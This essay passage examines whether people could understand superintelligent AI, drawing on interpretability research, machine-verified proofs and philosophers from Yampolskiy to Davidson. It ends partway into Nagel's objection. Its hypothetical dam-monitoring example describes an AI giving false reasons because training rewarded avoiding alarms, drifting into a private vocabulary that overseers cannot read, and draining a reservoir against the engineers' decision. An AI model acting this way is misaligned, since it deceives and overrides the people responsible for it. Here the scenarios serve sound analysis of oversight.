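# Whether humans and superintelligent AI could understand each other, and what follows if they cannot

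## What it would mean for people and AI to stop understanding each other

People and AI systems now communicate in human languages such as English and Korean, and people can usually follow the systems' answers. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether this would still be true if AI systems became far more capable than the people who use them. Such systems might work with ideas that no human has, or give familiar words new meanings. The disagreement is partly about the theoretical question of what one mind can express to another, but it also has practical importance, because people who cannot follow a machine's reasons may find it hard to correct it, supervise it or come to terms with it.

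Superintelligence, the extreme case, is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Researchers do not agree that any such system exists yet. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI is now generally smarter than the best scientists, but he was assessing a product his company sells (reported in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik*, 2026).

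*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports Microsoft's claim that its diagnostic tool is more than twice as accurate as physicians on complex cases, though the physicians in the comparison were generalists. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. Several have since needed retraction or amendment. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. So even before anyone builds a superintelligence, experts can receive answers from a machine that may be better than their own and that they cannot follow.

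Most of these systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts a network's internal settings until its outputs improve. The numbers that a network computes as it turns an input into an output are called its activations. No engineer writes the method a network uses to solve a task, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built. Researchers can read every activation exactly and still not know how the network reached its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can measure and move each atom at will. They point out that complete knowledge of the parts does not obviously lead to an understanding of how the whole system behaves.

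Recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes for itself on the way to an answer. People can read it, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that his company can rely on it less and less. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), following Ngo and colleagues, defines alignment as the task of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. A system could be well aligned even if nobody can follow its reasons, or badly aligned even if it is perfectly clear about what it is doing.

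### Human concepts and machine concepts

Much of the debate starts from a picture of two overlapping circles, one for what humans know (H) and one for what a machine knows (M). Been Kim, a computer scientist at Google, introduced it in connection with *Beyond interpretability*, her 2022 keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study a chess program. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant. For instance, someone who has the concept of a beak can use it to recognise birds. A machine concept is then a category or pattern that an AI system uses in its computation, whether or not people have a word for it.

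The overlap, written M ∩ H, contains what both have. For example, researchers have found patterns inside chess programs that track king safety, an idea any club player knows. H − M contains what only people have. M − H contains what only the machine has, and the standard example comes from Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo astonished expert observers with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move may have come from a general pattern on the board that humans had not thought of. Nobody has yet identified that pattern, so the example remains a plausible guess.

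People may learn a concept in M − H, and H then grows to include it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore reserve a smaller region of M − H for alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but which nobody can in practice explain in terms people understand. One of the main disputes is whether this region is large, small or empty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that it contains little of importance, but they say they offer no argument for this.

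The picture treats all people as if they knew the same things, but a grandmaster and a beginner bring very different concepts to a chess program's explanation. Four specialists could come to understand something a machine knows while everyone else still could not. The picture also makes the overlap look cleaner than it may be. Hewitt and colleagues expect that many seemingly shared concepts would differ on close inspection, such as a language model's notion of "sentiment". In an essay for DeepLearning.AI, Kim recalls an older finding from the University of Tübingen that image-recognition networks relied more on the texture of an elephant's skin than on the elephant's outline. Such a network and a child could both label the same photograph "elephant" while responding to different things.

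### Five ways communication can fail

Communication can fail for reasons other than missing concepts. Suppose a river authority uses an AI system to monitor its dams, and the system recommends taking one out of service and draining its reservoir before the spring rains. The engineers ask why, and the answer either doesn't help them understand or satisfies them when it shouldn't. This could happen for at least five reasons.

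The engineers may lack a concept for what the system has found, a pattern in the dam's seepage, its vibration and the growth of trees downstream that tends to come before a collapse. Each reading on its own is within limits, and engineering has no word for the combination. The remedy is to teach the engineers the concept, which the system could do by showing them dams with the pattern and dams without it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing such a lesson by giving the learners new examples and counting how often their verdict matches the machine's. If the verdicts match, the engineers could give the pattern a name.

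The message may also be too long or arrive too fast. Suppose every step of the argument uses terms from a first course in hydraulics, but there are four million steps, or the system revises them every minute as the river rises. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. An argument that is strong only because of computing power may contain no new ideas. The engineers already know the concepts, so they need a reliable summary, more time, more readers, or a program that checks the steps.

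Language can also drift. Two years ago the engineers could read the system's daily reports. Since then the system has exchanged most of its messages with other AI systems, and it has adopted new abbreviations and given old terms new meanings that nobody recorded. The reports became unreadable gradually, and the engineers, who had begun to skim them, did not notice. The authority would have done better to test regularly whether its staff could still read the reports, and to require the system to return to the older usage as soon as they could not.

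It is harder to notice that two parties are using the same word in different senses. The report calls the dam "unsafe", and the engineers take this to mean that it may collapse. But in the system's training data, most of the dams labelled "unsafe" were ones that regulators had shut, so the system learned a category closer to "likely to lose its licence". Because the two senses coincide for nearly every dam, nobody is confused enough to ask for a definition. To discover the difference, the engineers would have to look for a case where only one sense applies, such as a sound dam with a bad inspection record.

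The last possibility is that the system is insincere, meaning that the reasons it gives are not the ones that produced its recommendation. Perhaps training rewarded it for avoiding alarms, so it recommends emptying the reservoir because an empty one sets off none, and it cites cracks because engineers tend to accept that explanation. The engineers would understand the explanation fully, but it would be false. A richer shared vocabulary would not protect them, since a system that knows their language well can deceive them more effectively. They need evidence that does not depend on the system's own account, such as drill cores from the dam wall or an examination of the system's activations.

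The remedies can interfere with each other. A summary helps with length, but any step it omits could contain a double meaning or a false reason. Teaching people the system's own categories helps little if the system misdescribes them. Anyone who predicts that people and AI will stop understanding each other therefore has to specify which failure they mean. For example, a successful experiment in teaching chess players new ideas is evidence about whether people can learn concepts they lack, but it provides almost no evidence about drift or honesty.

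### Understanding, verifying and trusting

The engineers could act sensibly without following the system's argument. They understand the result if they know what closing the dam involves and what the system claims will happen if they don't close it. They understand the reasoning only if they grasp an accurate explanation of why the system recommends closing it. They verify the result if their own check shows that the wall is failing. They trust the source if they accept the recommendation because the system was right about the last forty dams.

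Of these, understanding the reasoning is the hardest to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect it with compression. On their account, a good explanation condenses many observations into a short form that a person can use to predict new ones. In the 1980s Stan Letovsky analysed what programmers said aloud while they maintained software, to learn what it means to understand a program. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that some of the answer carries over to proofs written by machines. A system's decision is incomprehensible when no human can fully grasp an accurate explanation of it, not merely when one expert cannot.

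A recent case in mathematics shows that people can check a proof without being able to follow it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with the help of Claude, the company's model. Mathematicians have understood the statement for more than a century and a half. For the proof, Alpöge supplied about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step, and no person could read them all. A day later the organisation that develops Lean ran the check and declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If the wider assessment bears this out, people will have a result that they understand and have verified, though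 no one has followed the argument from end to end.

Verification also covers less than it may seem to. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with Lean code attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Even so, a mathematician who works through the paper may be studying an argument that the computer never checked. For another OpenAI result, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced, so outsiders can neither understand nor verify the proof and can only decide whether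 to trust the people who have it.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, goes further in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written for the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority and says he does not *know* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He has a point, since hardly anyone who accepts a Lean proof has examined the checker. But Lean deserves more trust than a proof kept hidden, because programmers have written the core of its checker several times in different languages, and comparing the versions would probably reveal a bug in one of them.

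Mathematicians give two kinds of reason for wanting people to understand a result that is true and securely checked. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that a theorem enters shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that machines now produce proofs faster than people can deal with them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much friendlier to the new results but values understanding for what it makes possible. He expects that mathematicians who grasped the ideas behind all those results could use them to do all sorts of new things, unless people are content to leave that work to AI models as well. The same holds for the dam. Engineers who know why one wall is failing can look for the same trouble elsewhere, which they could not do if they had only verified the failure.

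### Conflict and isolation

People who think that understanding may fail worry about two outcomes. One is conflict, in which people and AI systems work against each other by force, sabotage, deceit or threats. For example, the engineers could overrule a recommendation that makes no sense to them, the system, which controls the gates, could drain the reservoir anyway, and the authority could then try to shut the system down. Conflict can also have other causes. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* reports Ward's reply to the question of how humans could keep control of AI for ever: "Unjust repression often leads to revolution." Such a revolt would be about control, and the two sides might understand each other very well. Evidence is needed to show that a failure of understanding makes conflict more likely or harder to settle.

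Isolation means that people lose access to the knowledge and decisions that shape their lives, even if nobody attacks them. In this version, an official signs the order to close the dam because the system has always been right before, and it is right again. Thirty years later, no engineer could run the river. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call people in this position "epistemically disempowered" and regard it as the default when machines push the frontier of knowledge ahead of them. Because isolation can result from trust that the machine fully deserves, a guarantee of good behaviour would not remove it. The two dangers also trade off, since people who hand over every disputed decision have less to fight about but also less say in what happens.

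### Four views

Some writers think that part of what advanced AI systems work out will stay beyond human understanding however well it is taught, because human minds have limits that machines need not share. Others reply that any thought can be translated, so people could follow whatever a machine can think, given enough time and the right tools. A third group worries more that people and machines may use the same words for different things even when a conversation seems to go well. A fourth group thinks people and AI systems don't need to understand each other completely and can cooperate through a partial common language that, in the words of Kim's keynote abstract, "will not be perfect" but will be useful.

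## The view that some AI reasoning will stay beyond human understanding

Writers give three different arguments for expecting some of the reasoning of advanced AI systems to stay beyond human understanding. An exact account of a decision may be impossible to simplify, human minds may be unable to form certain concepts, and a chain of reasoning may be too long for anyone to read. Writers often combine these arguments, but they lead to different conclusions, and some are much stronger than others.

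### Yampolskiy's two claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the strongest form of this view in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). His claims concern superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted settings. He accepts that people can fully understand a program that plays noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the "impossibility of providing an explanation for certain decisions made by an intelligent system" when the explanation must be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines incomprehensibility as the "impossibility of completely understanding any 100%-accurate explanation" of certain decisions, "by any human". The definitions overlap, because if people cannot understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and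 comprehensible. But Yampolskiy attributes unexplainability to the explanation itself, which nobody can simplify without making it less accurate, and he thinks another AI system would have the same trouble with it as a person. He attributes incomprehensibility to the limits of the person trying to understand the explanation.

His argument for unexplainability starts with a lender that uses a neural network to approve mortgages. The network weighs a hundred facts about an applicant and produces a yes or a no. If the lender hands over all the facts and all the weights, the explanation is accurate but useless, because it is a copy of the network. If the lender names only the two most important facts, the applicant can follow the explanation, but the other 98 also contributed, and two facts alone might have led to the opposite decision.

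Yampolskiy then restates this point by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can restore it exactly. A useful explanation likewise has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No compression method can shorten every file. There are eight strings of three binary digits (000, 001 and so on) but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one of the eight has no shorter string left to represent it. The same is true at any length. An AI system could restrict itself to decisions that compress well, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then sometimes pass over the best one.

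The counting is correct, and he could have made it stronger, since no method can shorten as many as one string in five hundred by ten digits or more. But nearly all of these strings are random noise, unlike a trained network's decisions. A network that does well on cases outside its training data must have learned some regularity, and regularity makes compression possible, although describing it may itself take a lot of space. So the argument shows that some conceivable decisions have no short exact explanation, but not that a superintelligence would make such decisions often or that they would be important.

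An explanation can also be exact without being complete. Suppose the applicant has no income, and the network would refuse anyone with no income, whatever the other 99 facts were. The lender can give that reason in one sentence and be wholly accurate. Some refusals will have no reason of this kind, because they depend on dozens of small factors at once. The lender would have to examine the network to find out which kind of refusal it had.

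Yampolskiy also uses "explanation" in two senses. In the mortgage case, an explanation describes how the network arrived at its answer. Later he says that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct, and his example is a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. The program may have examined millions of positions, but a player checking the sacrifice needs only the lines that lead to mate. So a short proof can justify a decision even when nobody can shorten the computation that produced it.

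Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility mostly by comparing stronger and weaker minds. In one of his examples, parents tell a five-year-old that a seed and an egg join in the mother's tummy, leaving out DNA and fertilisation because the child could not follow them. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult may be larger. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. This number is hard to interpret, because IQ scores rank people against each other and nobody knows how to assign one to a concept. Yampolskiy grants that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than coming up with it, which is why ordinary students can learn the calculus that Newton and Leibniz invented. The five-year-old will also understand DNA in ten years, so the example may illustrate a lack of schooling rather than of intelligence.

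In a more technical comparison, drawn from the theory of computation, Yampolskiy argues that people will stand to a superintelligence roughly as a finite automaton stands to a machine with an unlimited stack of memory. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, so it loses count when a formula has too many open brackets, whereas the machine with the stack can check whether brackets match in formulas of any length. Yampolskiy admits that no real machine has infinite memory, but says that one able to hold a trillion items would seem infinite to people, whose short-term memory holds about seven. However, a person with a pencil can check brackets by keeping a tally, so the limit of seven applies only to someone working entirely in their head.

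Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He reasons that if decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about. Even if one accepts it, the limit applies to machines as well as people, since a machine working within the same system can't prove those statements either.

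### How much understanding is enough

Yampolskiy's standard is complete understanding of a fully accurate explanation, which people seldom achieve with one another. He points out that most people can't say how they recognise a face. He also cites experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected made up reasons for what they had just done. He concludes that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex mind. But people still teach, argue with and correct each other, and a patient who asks a surgeon why she advises an operation doesn't expect her to describe what happened in her brain. Unexplainability in his sense therefore can't be enough to prevent communication.

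Under a weaker standard, an explanation would be adequate if it let people predict what the system will do in the cases they care about and notice when the system is wrong. The engineers in the dam example could meet this standard without knowing every weight in the network. They would need to predict which other dams the system would condemn and what new reading would lead it to withdraw its recommendation.

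Some of Yampolskiy's worries still apply under this standard. Any simplified explanation leaves something out, and people who can't follow the full version may be unable to judge whether the omission was harmless. He also warns that people who grow used to accepting answers without reasons would not notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative. These problems are serious, but they don't make the standard impossible to meet, and how serious they are depends on the decision and on what else people can check.

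### Limits built into the human mind

Philosophers argued that human thought has limits long before advanced AI existed. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind M cognitively closed to a property P if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". Monkeys may grasp properties that rats cannot, and people can grasp some that monkeys cannot, such as being an electron. Electrons are real whether or not monkeys can think about them. McGinn's argument depends on realism, the view that what exists does not depend on what anyone can conceive.

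He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed human minds did. Such a mind might see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so it would never understand. Similarly, people might see that a superintelligence's medicines work and ask why, but be unable to form the concepts in the answer.

McGinn admits that up to this point he has "just a possibility claim". In his positive case, he argues that people can never identify the property of the brain that explains consciousness. Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, reconstructs McGinn's later version of the argument from two premises. The first is that people understand things only by breaking them down into simple elements that combine according to laws. The second is that some aspects of the world, including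 consciousness, don't fit this pattern. Vlerick doubts the first, since economics and epidemiology rely on statistics and do not seem to work this way. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, machines might be just as unable to understand it. His argument supports the view about AI only if machines can form the concepts that people can't, and he gives no reason to think they can.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 for what he called epistemic boundedness. On Vlerick's account, he argued that human minds have a built-in structure, that any such structure limits the beliefs a mind can hold, and that some of the excluded beliefs are true and important. Fodor also thought that people are born with every basic concept they will ever have, including that of a proton, and can form new concepts only by combining these. A true science might then require a concept that people cannot form. *The End of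 Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science and information theory to argue against this theory of concepts, and concludes that in an important sense people do learn new ones. If that is correct, people's concepts are not fixed in the way Fodor supposed, though their ability to learn could still have limits.

Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) considers it a truism that such mysteries exist. The genetic endowment that lets humans grow arms and legs also prevents them from growing wings, and he expects it to limit their mental capacities in the same way. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but no amount of training will get them through one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they lack the concept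 of a prime number. Chomsky's argument depends on the premises that minds have limits as bodies do and that some truths lie outside the limits of the human mind.

The comparison with animals makes it hard to assume that humans alone have no limits. But rats can't write, build instruments or ask what the rule of the maze is, and these abilities may free humans from such limits. The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be explained. The comparison also doesn't show where any human limits are. Chomsky himself notes that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with sophisticated instruments.

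Vlerick's main objection is that to prove people are closed to something, one would have to show that no possible tool or form of cooperation could help, and he argues that none of Fodor, Chomsky or McGinn has done so. People can't fly by flapping their arms, but they can fly in aeroplanes. Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but Einstein conceived of them differently with the help of mathematics and the work of earlier scientists. Vlerick adds that different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. A bat finds a fly by echo and a frog finds it by sight, so a mind that lacks one way of representing the fly may still represent it in another.

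This is a good defence of human science, but it doesn't fully address AI. Vlerick accepts that alien scientists might represent the world in ways people could never understand. If an AI system were like one of those scientists, the engineers could perhaps establish by their own methods that the dam will fail, but still be unable to understand the system's reasoning. They might also have to depend on the system for help, like the colour-blind man Vlerick discusses, who learns which objects are red from his wife and has to trust her about each new one.

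It's also unclear what would count as understanding a machine's theory. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from feeling that one grasps it. Physicists can predict the behaviour of particles accurately with the equations of quantum mechanics, though they may never intuitively grasp how a particle can be in two places at once. Chomsky describes an earlier case, in which Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, as his own theory of gravity required. Scientists eventually stopped asking for a mechanism they could picture and accepted a theory they could understand. People might come to accept some of an AI system's discoveries in the same way, but they would need a theory equivalent to Newton's equations, which a list of the system's activations would not provide.

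### Arguments too long to follow

People can also fail to follow an argument even when every step is easy. Yampolskiy mentions that some proofs may be too long for anyone to survey, and there are mathematical reasons to expect such proofs to exist.

Some short statements have only very long proofs. Suppose a computer could calculate, from a statement's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. The computer could then decide whether the statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement of formal logic. So for any limit that a computer can calculate this way, some provable statement has only proofs that exceed it.

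Gödel announced his speed-up theorem in the same year. It shows that a stronger system can prove in a few lines some things that a weaker system can prove only at enormous length. A simplified example shows why. A consistent system S for arithmetic can express the statement G, "G has no proof in S of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols." If S contained a proof that short, S could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict G and make S inconsistent. So G is true. S can prove G by ruling out every shorter candidate, but any proof of G in S has at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding to S the assumption that S is consistent turns the argument above into a proof of G, which is tiny by comparison even with every logical step written out.

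A proof can be far shorter than that and still be too long for a person to understand. Reading a billion-line proof at one line a second, which leaves no time to think about any line, would take about 32 years without a break, or 95 years at eight hours a day. At the same rate, the 17 million lines of code that Levent Alpöge supplied for the Riemann hypothesis would take about 197 days without a break.

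As with the four million easy steps in the dam example, the limit here is time and memory, and it does not show that people lack a concept. A thousand readers who divided the proof between them and worked around the clock could finish in twelve days, and someone who lived for thousands of years could read it alone, in both cases without needing a new idea. But none of the thousand readers would have the whole argument in mind and be able to explain why the conclusion is true.

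Sometimes, though, an argument is long because an idea is missing. A mathematician who works in S and never considers whether S is consistent has only the enormous proof of G. Assuming that S is consistent allows a short one. Similarly, a machine might have an argument that is short in its own terms but a billion lines long in terms people already have. People can easily understand the extra assumption in Gödel's example, but they couldn't tell from the length of a machine's argument alone whether they were missing an idea they could learn, an idea they could never learn, or no idea at all.

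### Chess and domains without a limit

How often people fail to follow a superhuman system may depend on what it is doing. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes domains in which even superhuman play stays mostly within human understanding from domains without that limit. Chess seems to be in the first group, since people who study the games of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, can see what it is doing even when its style is strange. Manheim is less sure about Go. AlphaGo's 37th move may have made sense in terms experts already had, or they may have had to revise their understanding of the game to accommodate it.

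Some designs also have to be understandable to the people who use them. A city planned by an AI system would be a bad city if its residents couldn't find their way around it. But a treatment for ageing could work even if neither the patient nor the doctor understood it.

Even chess has parts that people can't follow. When only a few pieces remain, computers can work out the best move in every possible position and store the results in a table. Some forced wins in these tables take fifty moves, and the only reason for a given move may be that the computer has tried all the others. Manheim replies that the tables come from exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence. Each further choice multiplies the number of possibilities, so no system could search them all in a domain as large as the design of viruses. A system that succeeded there would have to use patterns to decide where to look.

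Manheim leaves open whether people could understand those patterns. They might be able to, because a pattern that narrows a search has to be much more compact than the search itself. But a pattern that is compact for a network with billions of weights might still be far too large for a person to understand.

The view is therefore well supported on length, since some correct arguments are too long for any person to read, and more capable machines could produce and use more of them. It is also safe to say that nobody will completely understand an exact account of everything a very large network computes, though this matters less if a partial account is enough to predict and correct the system. The claim that some machine concepts could never be taught to people is only plausible. It would be surprising if human brains were suited to every truth, but none of these writers has identified a machine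 concept that people tried and failed to learn, or shown that decisions as important as the one about the dam would depend on such a concept.

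## The view that any thought can be translated

Other writers doubt that anyone could find such a concept. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) that people could never have good reason to believe both that a creature speaks a language and that its language can't be translated. David Deutsch doubts it because he thinks humans are universal explainers. The two arguments have little in common, and Davidson's grew out of an older puzzle about how translation works.

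### A linguist without a dictionary

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a people no outsider has met. He called this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

She can observe only what reaches the speaker's senses and what he says and does. To test her guess, she has to say "Gavagai?" herself in various situations and see whether he agrees. If she waited for him to talk, he might say "animal" when one rabbit appeared and "rabbit" when the next did, and she would never learn that he would have accepted "animal" both times. She also has to find out which of his replies means yes. Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's remarks to him, since he will probably agree with them. She may eventually find that he accepts "Gavagai?" in nearly all the situations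 where she would accept "Rabbit?" and rejects it in nearly all the others.

Even a perfect match would not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life, or rabbit parts that are still attached. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so the speaker would agree in the same situations whichever the word meant, and nobody can point to one without pointing to the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as the one they saw a minute ago, because a rabbit lasts longer than a stage. But to ask this, she must already have translated "the same". If a colleague takes that phrase to mean "a stage of the same animal", the speaker's "yes" fits rabbit stages just as well.

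Quine concludes that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this conclusion sceptical because it implies that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Quine does not mean that one manual is right and the linguists lack the evidence to tell which.

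Quine never wrote out a complete pair of rival translation manuals, and he explained that doing so would mean translating a whole language twice. He later offered a small example from Japanese, which *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses. The Japanese phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a noun and a short word called a classifier. A translator can attach the classifier to the numeral, as a form of "five" used for counting animals, and translate the noun as "ox". Or the translator can attach it to the noun, which then means "cattle" in general, as in "five head of cattle". Quine held that neither account is right or wrong. But both translate the whole phrase as "five oxen", so the example shows only that people can divide up a phrase in two ways, not the more worrying claim that whole sentences have incompatible translations.

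Quine thinks that looking inside the speaker's head would not help. He grants that a bilingual person's nerves may hold a preferred way of matching sentences between the two languages, but a second bilingual could match them differently and speak each language in exactly the same way. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have since asked what determines the meaning of an AI system's words. Quine's linguist, though, has too many translations, and any of them would let her trade and argue with the speakers. His problem therefore gives little reason to think that people could not follow a machine's thoughts at all.

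### Charity, and Davidson's argument

Quine also noticed that translators avoid making people sound absurd. If a translation manual has speakers asserting flat contradictions, the manual is probably wrong. People do the same in their own language. When someone answers "yes and no", listeners assume that he takes the question in two senses, since he is unlikely to be contradicting himself. Quine called this policy the principle of charity, a name he took from the philosopher Neil Wilson.

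Davidson gave charity a much larger role. An interpreter cannot work out what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what they mean. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The interpreter can conclude this only by assuming that the friend sees roughly what is there.

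With a complete stranger, the interpreter has to make this assumption about nearly everything. She starts by supposing that most of the sentences the stranger accepts are true, and pairs each one with a condition that holds when he accepts it. She can later find that he is wrong about some things, but only if they agree about most others. If a man were wrong about everything to do with boats, nothing would connect his words with boats, so his beliefs would not be about boats at all. Davidson therefore holds that an interpreter can't interpret anyone without charity.

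Davidson argues against the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of categories through which a person, a culture or a species sorts its experience. Many thinkers had supposed that two groups could have schemes so different that neither could grasp the other's. Davidson associates schemes with languages. French and English speakers may share a scheme because each language can be translated into the other, so a radically different scheme would require a language that nobody could translate into ours.

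Davidson first considers total failure, where no significant range of sentences can be translated. He thinks any evidence that an activity can't be interpreted is equally evidence that it isn't speech. This would rule out the case at once, but he argues for the claim rather than stipulating it. He points out that speech requires very specific beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright, for example, must present himself as believing exactly that. It is hard to see how observers could credit a creature with such a belief if they couldn't translate anything it said.

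An opponent might argue that a chain of translations could lead to a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us so, we should wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would arise if we relied on one AI system to report what a more advanced one was thinking.

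The opponent needs a way to tell whether something is a language without relying on translation. Davidson finds two candidates in the literature. According to one, a language is whatever organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the separate things in it, and a language that sorts the world into separate things would have to pick out many of the same things as ours. People could then translate most of the language and identify the particular words that had no counterpart.

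The other candidate is that a language is whatever fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is just a set of true sentences, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson infers that we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation, and so have no clear idea of what such a scheme would be.

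That leaves partial failure, in which people can translate some of a language but not the rest. Here Davidson relies on the principle of charity. If a speaker rejects a sentence that we firmly accept, we can say that he disagrees with us or that we have mistranslated him, and no evidence forces us to choose. Davidson concludes that an interpreter could never have grounds for deciding that someone else's concepts or beliefs were utterly unlike hers. He does not conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if nobody can make sense of schemes being different, nobody can make sense of their being the same.

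### What Davidson's argument leaves open

Davidson's conclusion is about what people could judge. To infer from it that every mind is intelligible to people, one must also assume that there is nothing to a mind beyond what an interpreter could find in it. Davidson comes close to assuming this, since he thinks meaning and belief are the sort of thing that interpretation reveals. Someone who doesn't share that view can accept each step of his argument about recognition and still think the universe contains minds that no human would recognise.

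The appeal to Tarski is also weaker than it looks. It shows only that people can't use their own language to write a theory of truth for a language they can't translate. A superintelligence could write that theory in its own language. People also often have reason to think a sentence is true without being able to restate it. A patient who can't understand her surgeon's notes may still have reason to believe they are accurate, because his patients recover.

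Recognising a language without translating it is probably harder, but it may be possible. Suppose engineers show one machine a furnished room, the machine sends a stream of numbers to a second machine next door, and the second machine arranges its own furniture to match. After a thousand rooms, the engineers would have excellent evidence that the numbers carry information. They would also seem to have begun translating, as Davidson could point out, since they can now connect streams with rooms. But suppose they can decode only a tenth of each stream, and the second machine does worse at several other tasks whenever they delete the rest. They would then have good reason to think that the rest means something, and Davidson's argument doesn't show how much of it they will ever decode.

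The danger with AI is a partial failure of translation, since language models already answer in English. The failure could run in one direction, with the system able to express everything people say but also computing things that people can't express. Davidson sets this case aside in a parenthesis near the start of his paper: "I shall neglect possible asymmetries." His point that differences of concept blend into differences of belief still applies, but it is little practical help. If engineers can't understand part of a system's report on their dam, it hardly matters to them whether the system's concepts or its beliefs are the cause.

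### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel attacked this way of thinking in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Terence Rajivan Edward explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) that Nagel's target is the claim that whatever exists must be possibly conceivable by us. "Possibly" includes whatever people could learn to conceive of, so a man who has never seen snow can possibly conceive of it. "Us" means beings whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own.

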